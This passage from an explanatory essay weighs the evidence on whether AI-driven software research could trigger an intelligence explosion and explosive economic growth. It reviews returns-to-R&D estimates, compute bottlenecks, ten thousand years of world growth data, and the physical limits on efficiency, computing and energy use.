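| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 12 percent | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 150 percent | 1.4 |
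| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 110 percent | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 41 percent | 3.5 |
| US economy (TFP) | 1.4 percent | 0.25 to 0.32 |

Every estimate for software is well above the one for the US economy, but the estimates are too uncertain to show whether the true values are above or below 1. The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is possible. For image recognition, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 0.8 to 2.4.

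Except for chess, each software estimate relies on a single average rate of progress and a count of the people who published papers in the field. The SAT estimate, the highest in the table, is based on some of the poorest data. Erdil and colleagues derived its rate of progress from the two-year doubling time of Moore's law and a statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

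Some of the measures don't quite match the question either. An explosion with fixed hardware depends on how much computing a finished AI system needs to run, but the image-recognition data measure the computing needed to train a system, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how many examples it needs. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary from Epoch AI, where Erdil and colleagues did this work, gives the most weight to chess because it has the best data. Eth and Davidson give more weight to image recognition, which is closer to today's leading AI systems. That change in weighting is enough to move the central estimate from just below the threshold to well above it.

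Eth and Davidson also considered algorithms in general, including many unrelated to AI. They divided a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, and got an r of about 4. They warn readers to be very skeptical of this figure. The same method gives 2.4 for Stockfish, about three times the value that Erdil and colleagues found with a more careful analysis.

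They then adjusted r upward for two reasons. Better training methods combine with other improvements, such as tools that help a finished model solve harder problems, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities might double it again, since the estimates only cover doing the same things more efficiently. Their best guess was an r between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty. Both adjustments are judgments, not measurements, and without them the better-supported estimates are close to 1.

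An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argues that experts disagree so much because all this work has used flawed data and models. For example, the estimate of r depends heavily on what counts as research effort. For chess, one could count only the people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower group usually grows much faster, so counting only that group gives a much lower estimate of r.

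### Scarce computing power

The historical estimates also come from a period when researchers had increasing computing power. AI researchers need it to test their ideas, so some of the progress attributed to people may be due to larger and more numerous experiments. For Stockfish, effort is measured by the number of tests, so its r reflects the effect of more testing and is little evidence of what more thinking would achieve with the same number of tests.

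Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 when hardware is fixed, a range that includes the threshold of 1. One of their reasons is that each new generation of hardware may have made new easy discoveries possible, because nobody had yet designed algorithms for computers of that size. With fixed hardware, these easy discoveries would run out.

They also describe ways around a shortage. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can sometimes predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

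Whether these methods would be enough depends on how well thinking can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they describe as the first estimate of this for leading AI companies. In their main model, the two are good substitutes, so an explosion could go ahead with limited computing power. In a second model, useful experiments must grow with the size of the best AI systems. Researchers could then hardly replace computing power at all, so a hundred times as many AI researchers with the same chips would achieve little more than before.

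So the answer changes completely depending on which experiments we assume matter. Whitfill and Wu also had limited data on wages and on the computing power used for research. They plan randomised trials, which could show more directly what happens when researchers get more computing power or more help.

Training new models also takes time, sometimes several months for the most powerful ones, and an AI can't benefit from an improved successor until the training is finished. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion without preventing it, because developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could train a model with ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time. Suppose training first takes two months, and each new model takes two thirds as long as the previous one. Then training any number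 of models takes no more than six months in total. If developers instead have to use every gain to make models larger, training times don't shrink and the acceleration stalls.

### Tasks that only people can do

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI already does all the research. It also treats research effort as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

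Tadepalli's model divides AI research into tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve quickly enough.

Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and never learns the rest. People move to the remaining 10 percent, which becomes the bottleneck. However efficient the AI gets, total research can't exceed what the people could do alone by more than a factor of

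(1/0.1)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for too little on others. If σ is 0, it doesn't make up for it at all, and the maximum speed-up is tenfold, just as for the ten-month project. At 0.61, the value that Tadepalli uses, the maximum is about 370-fold.

Suppose AI can do every task but never becomes more efficient. If the available chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers and there are also 100 people, research effort can't exceed that of 1,100 researchers. Learning more tasks before then only spreads the same AI labour across more of them, without raising this limit.

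To state the two conditions, let η be the percentage by which efficiency rises when AI technology improves by 1 percent, and μ the percentage by which the share of human-only tasks shrinks. An explosion then requires

λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

If η is 1, the efficiency condition is the same as r > 1. The capability condition is new, and it allows an explosion even though AI never learns every task, as long as the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking fast enough.

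Tadepalli took the rate of efficiency gains from earlier studies and estimated capability from METR's measure of task length. The calculation assumes that long tasks become rarer in a regular way, so that each doubling of the length AI can handle removes the same proportion of the remaining human tasks. Dividing each left-hand side by its right-hand side gives a return that has to be greater than 1:

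| Kind of progress | Central estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Both central estimates pass, but the one for efficiency barely does. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

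The 49 percent is not a forecast, because the model holds hardware fixed and counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, leaving out what they use for experiments and training. If progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models, as in Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic case, the true chance with fixed hardware is lower. But hardware is unlikely to stay fixed, and more of it would make an acceleration easier.

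AI companies now report that their own systems speed up their research, but each company publishes a different statistic. Tadepalli points out that it isn't clear whether these are the right statistics for predicting an explosion. For example, an AI system might write most of a company's code while people still choose the experiments. A high share of AI-written code would then show that AI was doing much of the work, but not whether the resulting models were improving faster.

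### From better software to faster economic growth

If r is above 1 for AI software, software research would accelerate, but world output might still not explode, because most of what people buy also depends on machines, materials and energy. Vinding notes that world economic growth has closely followed growth in energy use, and he sees little reason why better software should make energy production explode. This objection is stronger against a growth explosion than against a software explosion.

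The hardware could also improve, though. Davidson estimated that each doubling of total research spending on computing hardware has halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. Eth and Davidson caution that these figures may be too high. Epoch AI concludes that its estimates are not strong evidence for an explosion from software alone, but finds accelerating growth likely if AI can automate research while people also increase the computing power that AI runs on. That would take more chips and electricity, so how fast output grew would still depend partly on how quickly people and machines could build factories and power stations.

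## What the long record of economic growth shows

Software and computer chips have only a few decades of history, but economists have estimated world output back to the beginnings of farming. Growth sped up enormously over those ten thousand years, which leads some forecasters to expect another acceleration. Others draw the opposite conclusion, because growth has been steady or slowing in the richest countries since about 1900 and slowing in the world as a whole since the 1960s.

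### Ten thousand years of growth rates

The first three rows below show when growth in gross world product (GWP) first passed each rate, in the data Davidson used. Vinding took the averages for the 1960s and 2010s from World Bank data. The last figure is the World Bank's estimate in *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook*. The Bank expects growth to stay near that rate through 2027.

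| Date | Growth of world output per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| about 5000 BCE | 0.03 percent | 2,300 years |
| about 1400 | 0.3 percent | 230 years |
| shortly after 1900 | 3 percent | 23 years |
| 1960s | just above 5 percent | 14 years |
| 2010s | about 3 percent | 23 years |
| 2025 | 2.7 percent | 26 years |

Growth took about 6,400 years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, but only about 500 years to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Davidson notes that a naive extrapolation would bring growth of 30 percent within a few decades. The simplest version of that extrapolation has already failed, because growth would have reached 30 percent in the 1940s if the next tenfold rise had been quicker by the same factor as the last one.

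By contrast, in the frontier countries, which have the highest incomes and most advanced technology, output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Poorer countries can grow faster, but only until they catch up. Forecasters who rely on the frontier trend therefore expect world growth to settle at around 2.5 percent or less.

### How good the early figures are

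Davidson's long-run data come from his colleague David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), which estimates total income from population and income per person. For 10,000 BCE, it multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year, a standard figure for bare subsistence, to get $1.6 billion. Most of the early population figures come from the historians McEvedy and Jones, who joked that they had occasionally "just pulled numbers out of the sky."

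Population estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but researchers often copied one another's figures, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Roodman used error ranges of 1 percent for the year 2000, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. For years before 1500, he filled gaps in the income data by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. In his data, income therefore falls slightly during the century of the Black Death, although historians think that survivors in Europe became richer.

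Economic growth has clearly accelerated over the long run. If world output had always grown by 3 percent a year, it would have been as low in about 1656 as it actually was in 10,000 BCE. But we can't learn much from the data about whether growth was faster in one ancient period than in another.

### Population and ideas

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of world population data. The larger the population had been, the faster it had grown. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

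In a 1993 paper covering a million years, the economist Michael Kremer used the ideas feedback loop to explain the earlier acceleration. While most people lived near subsistence, better technology mainly meant more food and therefore more people. Unlike a plough, an idea can be used by everyone at once, so a larger population produced more ideas for each person to use. Kremer found that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size until people began to respond to higher incomes by having fewer children.

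Scott Alexander's essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* applies this account to AI. It argues that AI could close the loop again even if it were no smarter than people, because money could then buy more researchers.

Davidson dates the break in the loop to about 1880, but world growth kept rising for another eighty years. One reason is that he was describing the richest countries, while population growth worldwide kept rising until 1968. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) finds that world output followed an accelerating curve from the year 1000 until about 1955, then moved to a slower path. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that population and output accelerated together until 1973, with output rising roughly as the square of population. Both dates fit the peak in population growth well.

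### Roodman's projection

Roodman built a model in which the growth rate of world output depends on its size, with random shocks added to represent events like plagues and wars. Leaving out the shocks and a small correction for depreciation, the equation is

growth rate of GWP = s × GWP^B

where s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so the growth rate rises by almost half each time world output doubles. An economy that followed this rule would reach infinite output on a finite date.

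Starting from 2019 output, the model's median date is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Other choices of data give medians between 2041 and 2060. When Roodman raised or lowered all the historical figures according to their error ranges, the date moved by only three or four years. But this test shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so it doesn't cover errors that make one period look better than the next. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson reports that the model gives a 50 percent chance of growth reaching 30 percent a year by 2043.

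In the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. That figure comes from the single best-fitting version of the equation, and it accounts for random events but not for uncertainty about the equation's values or the possibility that the equation is wrong. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account of the work, he interprets the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could either surge or collapse. When he added natural resources that growth depletes, one simulated explosion quickly turned into a collapse.

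Roodman also checked how well the model would have predicted each new figure from the earlier ones. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. The model therefore failed to anticipate the Industrial Revolution. Since 1990, every figure has been at a low percentile, and Roodman acknowledges that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, adds that the percentiles have generally kept falling since 1980, which suggests the fit is getting worse.

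If world output had followed a smooth path to infinity in 2047, as Roodman's model projects, it would have grown by about 55 percent between 2019 and 2025, and annual growth would now be above 8 percent. According to the World Bank, output per person was 10 percent higher in 2025 than just before the pandemic. Population rose by roughly 5 or 6 percent, so total output grew by about 16 percent. Starting the same equation from 2025 output moves the projected date from 2047 to about 2050. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, but growth was already well below the model's path in 2019.

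One commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* argues that this kind of failure needs no long explanation, because models of early growth naturally stop working at some point. In his essay, Roodman responds to a similar idea by noting that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, though he doesn't claim to know whether the current one will.

### Vinding's doublings

Vinding measures economic history in doublings of output instead of years. Roodman's figures show that the world economy doubled about nine times in the nearly 12,000 years before 1820, and between six and seven times in the two centuries after. Vinding observes that growth has fallen from about 6 percent a year in 1965 to about 3 percent now, although output has doubled three times since then. He could find no earlier case in which growth was lower after three doublings than before them. For example, the last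 three doublings before the Industrial Revolution lasted from about 600 BCE to 1715, and growth was clearly faster at the end.

He infers that the highest growth rates may already be behind us. He calls this weak evidence and says it doesn't rule out an explosion. It mainly counts against the argument that history points to another acceleration. Hanson made such an argument in 2000, describing history as a series of periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. By Roodman's account, Hanson's pattern suggests the economy would double in a matter of days in the next period.

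Roodman's model makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy, so doublings are a sensible scale for testing it. With B at 0.55, the growth rate should have more than tripled over three doublings, but it fell. This failure is barely visible on a graph of ten thousand years because it covers only the last few decades.

Vinding's figures need some correction. His 6 percent comes from estimates by the economist Brad DeLong. According to Roodman, DeLong added a fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Spread evenly, that adds about 0.7 percentage points a year. The World Bank figures for recent decades contain no such adjustment. Without the adjustment, DeLong's estimate of growth in 1965 falls to a little over 5 percent, which agrees with the World Bank's average for the 1960s.

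The size of the fall also depends on how one adds up countries' output. In Roodman's data, which adjust for price differences between countries, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 percent a year. Such data usually give more weight to poorer countries, many of which have grown quickly. On that measure, growth had fallen by nearly a third by 2019, while in the World Bank's figures it had fallen by almost half by 2025. Vinding is right on both measures that growth has fallen.

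His claim that the fall has no precedent rests on fewer cases than "the entire history of growth" suggests. There have been only 15 or 16 doublings since 10,000 BCE, enough for about five separate spans of three doublings. Going back a million years adds perhaps two more, based on very speculative data. Counting in doublings also hides earlier periods of stagnation. Between the years 1 and 1000, income per person fell from $467 to $453. This very long slowdown takes up little room on a scale of doublings because output barely grew.

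### Past the peak, or levelling off

Vinding suggests that a better model than Roodman's would have growth rates rise to a peak around 1960 and then fall roughly symmetrically. Growth first passed 3 percent shortly after 1900 and is near 3 percent again now, which fits this model. But as with Huebner's bell curve for inventions, the symmetry is an assumption, because the data contain only one peak and part of the decline.

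A different curve fits the recent decline as well. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) used World Bank data in which growth was 2.7 percent in 2014, and found that it was levelling off at about 2.5 percent. If growth instead kept falling by about 0.4 percentage points a decade, as it has since the 1960s, it would reach zero in the 2080s. Neither curve leads to an explosion. The falling trend puts growth in 2025 at about 2.6 percent, which is too close to the latest estimate of 2.7 percent to show which curve is right.

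### Separating the two explanations

Both accounts explain why growth is no longer accelerating. In the population account, the feedback loop between ideas and population broke because richer people had fewer children. In Vinding's account, population also mattered, but people had already made many of the most valuable innovations. The accounts differ on what should happen if research effort keeps growing while population growth falls.

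Slower population growth directly accounts for a little under half of the slowdown in total growth, which is roughly population growth plus growth in output per person. Since the 1960s, world population growth has fallen by about 1 percentage point, while total growth has fallen by about 2.4 points in the World Bank's figures. The rest of the decline is slower growth per person, which could come from exhausted innovations, the end of rapid catch-up in countries such as Japan, or the effect of population growth on the supply of new ideas.

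In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet output per person has grown by a fairly steady 1.7 percent a year since 1820. If the growth of ideas depended only on the number of people, growth in output per person should have slowed much earlier. Roodman finds this steadiness puzzling because steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth.

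The population account can explain the American record if what matters is the number of researchers. A rising share of Americans went into research, so research effort kept growing by about 5 percent a year after the Second World War even as population growth fell. At the ratio Erdil and Besiroglu took from Bloom and colleagues, this would support productivity growth of about 1.7 percent a year. Total factor productivity grew by about 2 percent a year until 1973, and some decline after that was to be expected. But the account doesn't easily explain why productivity growth has been well below 1 percent since 2008. This favours Vinding's explanation only modestly, because firms and regulations could also be making it harder to turn new ideas into growth.

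Countries such as Japan and China are less useful for this comparison because much of their growth came from inventions made abroad. Roodman had hoped to test his model on separate continents before 1500, when they had little contact, but the data were too sparse.

The timing of the slowdown somewhat favours the population account. World output and world population both grew fastest in the 1960s, which is about when the account predicts that an acceleration driven by population would end. Exhausted innovations could also have caused growth to peak then, but that explanation does not link the date to birth rates.

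*The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* (Kenny, 2023) combines the two accounts. In its model, better technology raises output and makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate them for longer. At first, the extra education speeds up innovation enough to make up for slower population growth. Later it brings smaller gains, because researchers must learn more before they can contribute and must work in larger teams. Technology therefore follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In the model, it keeps improving as long as there are people, but it does not accelerate a second time.

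Population projections support the first part of Kenny's forecast. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) reports that births worldwide peaked at 146 million in 2012 and had fallen to 132 million by 2025. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. Without AI, then, the two accounts lead to much the same forecast of slowing growth.

They differ over whether AI could restart the acceleration. Growth up to 2025 is a poor test of that, because people still did most of the research behind it.

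### What economists and forecasters make of the trends

Most economists expect growth to stay low. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, experts predicted on average that output per person would grow by 2.1 percent a year until 2100. All of them thought there was a 90 percent chance that it would average less than 5 percent. But the organisers showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and didn't ask about AI or explosive growth. The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. The survey is good evidence that economists don't expect an explosion, but weaker evidence that they have considered the arguments for one.

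Davidson gives more weight to the steady trend when forecasting the next few years, because its data are newer and better. The ten-thousand-year acceleration gets increasing weight for more distant dates. This seems reasonable if one knows nothing about the causes. Once population explains the earlier acceleration, though, its relevance to future growth depends on whether AI can take over the role of population growth.

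Shah accepted the slowdown as significant evidence for Vinding's view. He suggested that the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families, might explain the slowdown, but said he hadn't thought this through in detail.

Karnofsky strongly agreed that forecasters should account for the slowdown across doublings. From economic trends alone, he put the chance of a growth explosion this century at perhaps 5 to 10 percent, far below the near-certainty in Roodman's model.

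## How much room for improvement technologies have left

Physical laws put some bounds on how much further technology could improve. A technology's room for improvement is the factor by which its performance could still rise before reaching a limit.

We can estimate a technology's room for improvement by choosing a measure of its performance, such as the share of its electricity that a motor turns into motion, and dividing the highest possible value by today's value. Physics sets the upper limit, which for a motor is 100 percent. The effective limit, the best that anyone could achieve in practice, may be lower because of friction, heat or cost. A motor that is already 90 percent efficient can improve by a factor of at most 100/90, or 1.11. If no real motor could exceed 97 percent, the factor would be only 1.08.

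How much room for improvement a technology has left depends on which quantity is measured. Raising a motor's efficiency from 90 to 99 percent gives 10 percent more motion from the same electricity, but cuts the wasted energy by nine tenths. An engineer who has to keep the motor cool might call that a tenfold improvement. For economic growth, the 10 percent usually matters more, because people pay for the motion.

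### Machines that run on energy

Vinding's claim that many machines already run at around 90 percent efficiency comes from the physicist Tom Murphy. *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), a post on Murphy's blog Do the Math, lists electric motors, pumps, battery charging, hydroelectric power and electricity transmission as examples. Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* (2022) gives a range of 80 to 90 percent for motors.

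Engines that run on heat have more room. Their efficiency can't exceed

(Th − Tc) / Th

where Th is the temperature of the hot part and Tc that of the surroundings, both in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). With a hot part at 1,500 kelvin and surroundings at 300, the limit is 80 percent. Murphy put real power plants at 30 to 40 percent and doubted that engineers could double that. Refrigerators were within a factor of three of their own limit. LED lamps are also about a factor of three from the limit for white light, after a tenfold gain over incandescent bulbs.

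Murphy then estimated how much the energy efficiency of the whole economy could improve. About two thirds of US energy went through heat engines, so large gains elsewhere add little. For example, furnaces and water heaters used a tenth of the country's energy. Replacing them all with perfect heat pumps would cut that use by 90 percent, but would cut total energy use by only 9 percent. He concluded that overall efficiency could about double, though he acknowledged that others might prefer a factor of three or four. At the recent pace of roughly 1 percent a year, a doubling would take 70 years.

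Switching to a different technology can avoid the limit on a particular machine. By Murphy's figures, a petrol car turns about 20 percent of its energy into motion and a battery car about 70 percent. Most of this gain disappears if the electricity comes from a fossil-fuel power plant, because the overall efficiency falls to about 25 percent. But solar panels and wind turbines don't need a heat engine, so an economy that switches to them may have room to improve by more than a factor of two.

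### Solar cells and signals

A solar cell with a single light-absorbing layer can convert at most 33.7 percent of sunlight into electricity. Some of the light has too little energy per particle to free an electron in the layer, and the rest has more than enough, so the excess turns into heat. For silicon, the usual material, the limit is 29.4 percent, according to research cited in *Highlights of mainstream solar cell efficiencies in 2025*. In April 2026, pv magazine reported that the Chinese manufacturer LONGi had announced a silicon cell with an efficiency of 28.13 percent (*Longi announces world record efficiency of 28.13% for silicon solar cell*). The efficiency of such cells can therefore rise by a factor of at most about 1.05.

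Adding a second layer, made of a crystal called a perovskite, raises the efficiency limit to about 43 percent because it can use parts of the spectrum that silicon uses poorly. pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026) reports a record from July 2026, which leaves room for efficiency to rise by a factor of 1.21. LONGi's two-layer record was 33.9 percent in November 2023, so its record efficiency has grown by about 1.7 percent a year. At that pace it would reach the limit in about 11 years, but progress will probably slow down before then.

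More layers raise the limit further, but no cell can exceed the limit set by the heat-engine formula. The Sun's surface is at about 5,800 kelvin, so a cell at 300 kelvin can convert at most about 95 percent of sunlight, and practical limits are lower. *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* puts the efficiency of the best existing panels above 40 percent, which fits Vinding's claim that solar efficiency can roughly double at most.

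Ordinary solar panels have more room for improvement than record cells. Murphy assumed in 2011 that typical panels were 15 percent efficient, and LONGi now has single-layer panels certified at 26.4 percent and two-layer panels certified at 31.4 percent.

Vinding's other main example, the speed of signals, is even closer to its limit. Light travels through glass fibre at about two thirds of its speed in empty space, so long-distance signals can become at most 1.5 times as fast. The speed of light limits how quickly a message can arrive, but not how much information a cable can carry per second.

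### Energy per computation

Computers are much further from their physical limits. Erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, known as Landauer's limit. At room temperature, one joule is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts this into a limit for the arithmetic that AI systems do. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and produces one loses 8 bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. Rounding up to 10 erasures per operation gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

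Chips performed about 10^13 operations per joule when Forethought made the estimate, so they had room to improve about 3 million-fold, or 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). But Forethought also cites an Epoch AI estimate that chips of the current kind can improve only about 200-fold. According to Vinding, one reason for the lower figure is that silicon transistors can't become smaller than an atom, and quantum effects cause problems well before they get that small.

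Getting from 200-fold to 3 million-fold would therefore take a different kind of chip, and nobody knows whether one that works near Landauer's limit would be practical. The number of erasures per operation matters much less, since needing 100 instead of 10 would still leave room for a 300,000-fold improvement. There might also be more room than the limit implies, because a reversible computer avoids erasing information and could in principle use less energy.

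In *The future of growth*, Vinding (2017) cites a far more distant limit. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 10^51 operations per second, about 40 orders of magnitude beyond existing computers. If performance doubled every two years, computers would reach that limit in about 250 years. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found that no civilisation could keep up such doublings for more than 600 years, even if it expanded through space at the speed of light. As Vinding acknowledges, practical limits will probably come much sooner.

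### AI software and chip production

Forethought measures the room for AI progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. Better software, better chips and more chips all increase it.

The software estimate compares training an AI model with human learning. Forethought estimated that a brain does about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, and assumed that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take about 10^29. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, matching human learning efficiency would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100,000, or 5 orders of magnitude.

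The brain isn't the limit, however. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, often from poor material, and the brain has to fit in a skull and run on food. Forethought estimates that better data and algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. That brings the total to 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

The two ends of this range differ by a factor of a million. Even the first 5 orders of magnitude are uncertain, because the comparison includes what a brain does in one lifetime but not the evolution that shaped it, which may account for some of a person's apparent efficiency. But software developers would only have to find a starting point like the one evolution provided once, and could then reuse it for every model. The estimate also covers only training efficiency, so other kinds of software progress could add to the total.

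Forethought starts its estimate for chip production with electricity. Data centres used 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10 to 20 percent of that. AI's share of the world's electricity could therefore rise about 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 percent. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture by about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow 300,000 times as much energy for AI chips, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Collecting the Sun's entire output in space would add about 9 more orders of magnitude.

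| Source of effective compute | Room (orders of magnitude) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 | 12 |
| Better chips, close to Landauer's limit | about 6 | 18 |
| More chips, using energy collected on Earth | about 5 | 23 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | about 9 more | 32 |

With current types of chips, the second row would be about 2, and every later total would be 4 lower. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods. The note also leaves out regulation and diminishing returns, either of which could stop progress long before physical limits do.

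### From room to time

How long the room lasts depends on how fast an economy uses it up. At a steady growth rate g, written as a fraction,

years until the limit = ln(room) / ln(1 + g)

| Room | Example | At 2 percent a year | At 30 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | Motor at 90 percent efficiency | 5 years | 5 months |
| 2 | Energy efficiency of the US economy | 35 years | 2 years 8 months |
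| 200 | Energy efficiency of current kinds of chip | 268 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | Illustration | 349 years | 26 years |
| 300,000 | Energy for AI chips on Earth | 637 years | 48 years |
| 10^12 | AI software | 1,395 years | 105 years |

The time a technology takes to reach its limit depends on the logarithm of its remaining room for improvement, so even a large error in estimating the limit may not change that time much. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software becomes about four times as efficient every year. At that pace, 12 orders of magnitude of improvement would take about 20 years. Nine would take about 15 years and fifteen about 25, so a millionfold difference in the limit changes the time by about ten years. If progress accelerated, the technology would reach its limit sooner.

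These times apply to each technology separately. If motors became perfect after five months, the world economy could keep growing, since people could still build more motors. And software that was a trillion times as efficient wouldn't make the world a trillion times as rich.

### Limits on energy and heat

Once a type of machine can't be made more efficient, people can get more output from it only by building more of the machines and supplying more energy. Murphy reports that energy use per dollar of world output has fallen by about 1 percent a year. If that continued, energy use would have to grow by almost 29 percent a year for output to grow by 30 percent.

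*Galactic-scale energy* (2011), a Murphy blog essay reposted by Resilience, calculates how long energy use could keep growing by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold per century. Murphy started from 12 terawatts (trillion watts), his figure for world energy use at the time. The last column applies 30 percent growth to the same limits.

| Energy source | Multiple of starting use | Years at 2.3 percent | Years at 30 percent |
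|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land, 20 percent efficient | 600 | 275 | 24 |
| The same panels, 100 percent efficient | 3,000 | 345 | 30 |
| Perfect panels on land and oceans | 10,000 | 400 | 35 |
| The Sun's entire output | 3 × 10^13 | 1,350 | 118 |
| All the stars in the Milky Way | 3 × 10^24 | 2,450 | 215 |

Murphy's 2022 article starts from 18 terawatts instead, which shortens the times in the last column by less than two years.

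The second row shows that Forethought's estimate for chip production is generous. By Murphy's figures, capturing 3,000 times as much energy would require covering all land with solar panels that were 100 percent efficient. Covering a tenth of the land with panels that were 20 percent efficient would give about a 60-fold increase, and chip production's room to grow would fall from about 5 orders of magnitude to just under 4.

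The limits in space are even harder to reach. Murphy notes that a shell 4 millimetres thick around the Sun, at the distance of the Earth's orbit, would take as much material as the Earth contains. The last row is impossible at either growth rate, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and nobody could reach most of its stars in time.

Nuclear fusion would not depend on sunlight, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. In simplified form, Murphy's equation for the surface temperature in kelvin is

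T = [(F × (1 − a) + p) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

Here F is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), a is the share the Earth reflects (0.293), and σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10^−8). The 33 allows for greenhouse gases. The term p is the power people produce divided by the area of the Earth's disc, about 0.14 watts per square metre at 18 terawatts.

With these numbers, energy from sources other than sunlight could grow a little over 300-fold before its heat alone warmed the Earth by 3 degrees. That would take about 250 years at 2.3 percent annual growth and 22 years at 30 percent. The surface would reach the boiling point of water after about 420 years at the slower rate and 37 years at the faster one. The equation leaves out effects that amplify warming, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, so the 300-fold limit is probably too high. Solar power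 adds much less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) applies similar reasoning to any Earth-like planet whose inhabitants keep increasing their energy use exponentially. Converting energy always produces waste heat, so no better power source would remove the problem for a civilisation that stayed on its planet.

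Even if energy use rose 14-fold, as output would in ten years of growth at 30 percent, it would remain well below these limits.

### Limits on the size of the economy

Vinding uses Murphy's calculation, along with the limits on computing, to argue that growth must soon, on a cosmic timescale, fall to nearly zero. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, reached a similar conclusion from the number of atoms in our galaxy. At 2 percent growth a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach this limit within about 250 years, and if it doubled every month, within 20.

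Vinding thinks the highest growth rates may already be behind us, while Karnofsky thinks growth might stagnate, explode or collapse before the economy reaches its limits. Those limits are compatible with all of these outcomes, because they constrain how large the economy can become much more tightly than how fast it can grow on the way.

Karnofsky reports in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* that some readers objected that creativity could keep raising the quality of life without using more materials. One could raise the same objection to energy limits, since a haircut or a song can become more valuable without using more energy.

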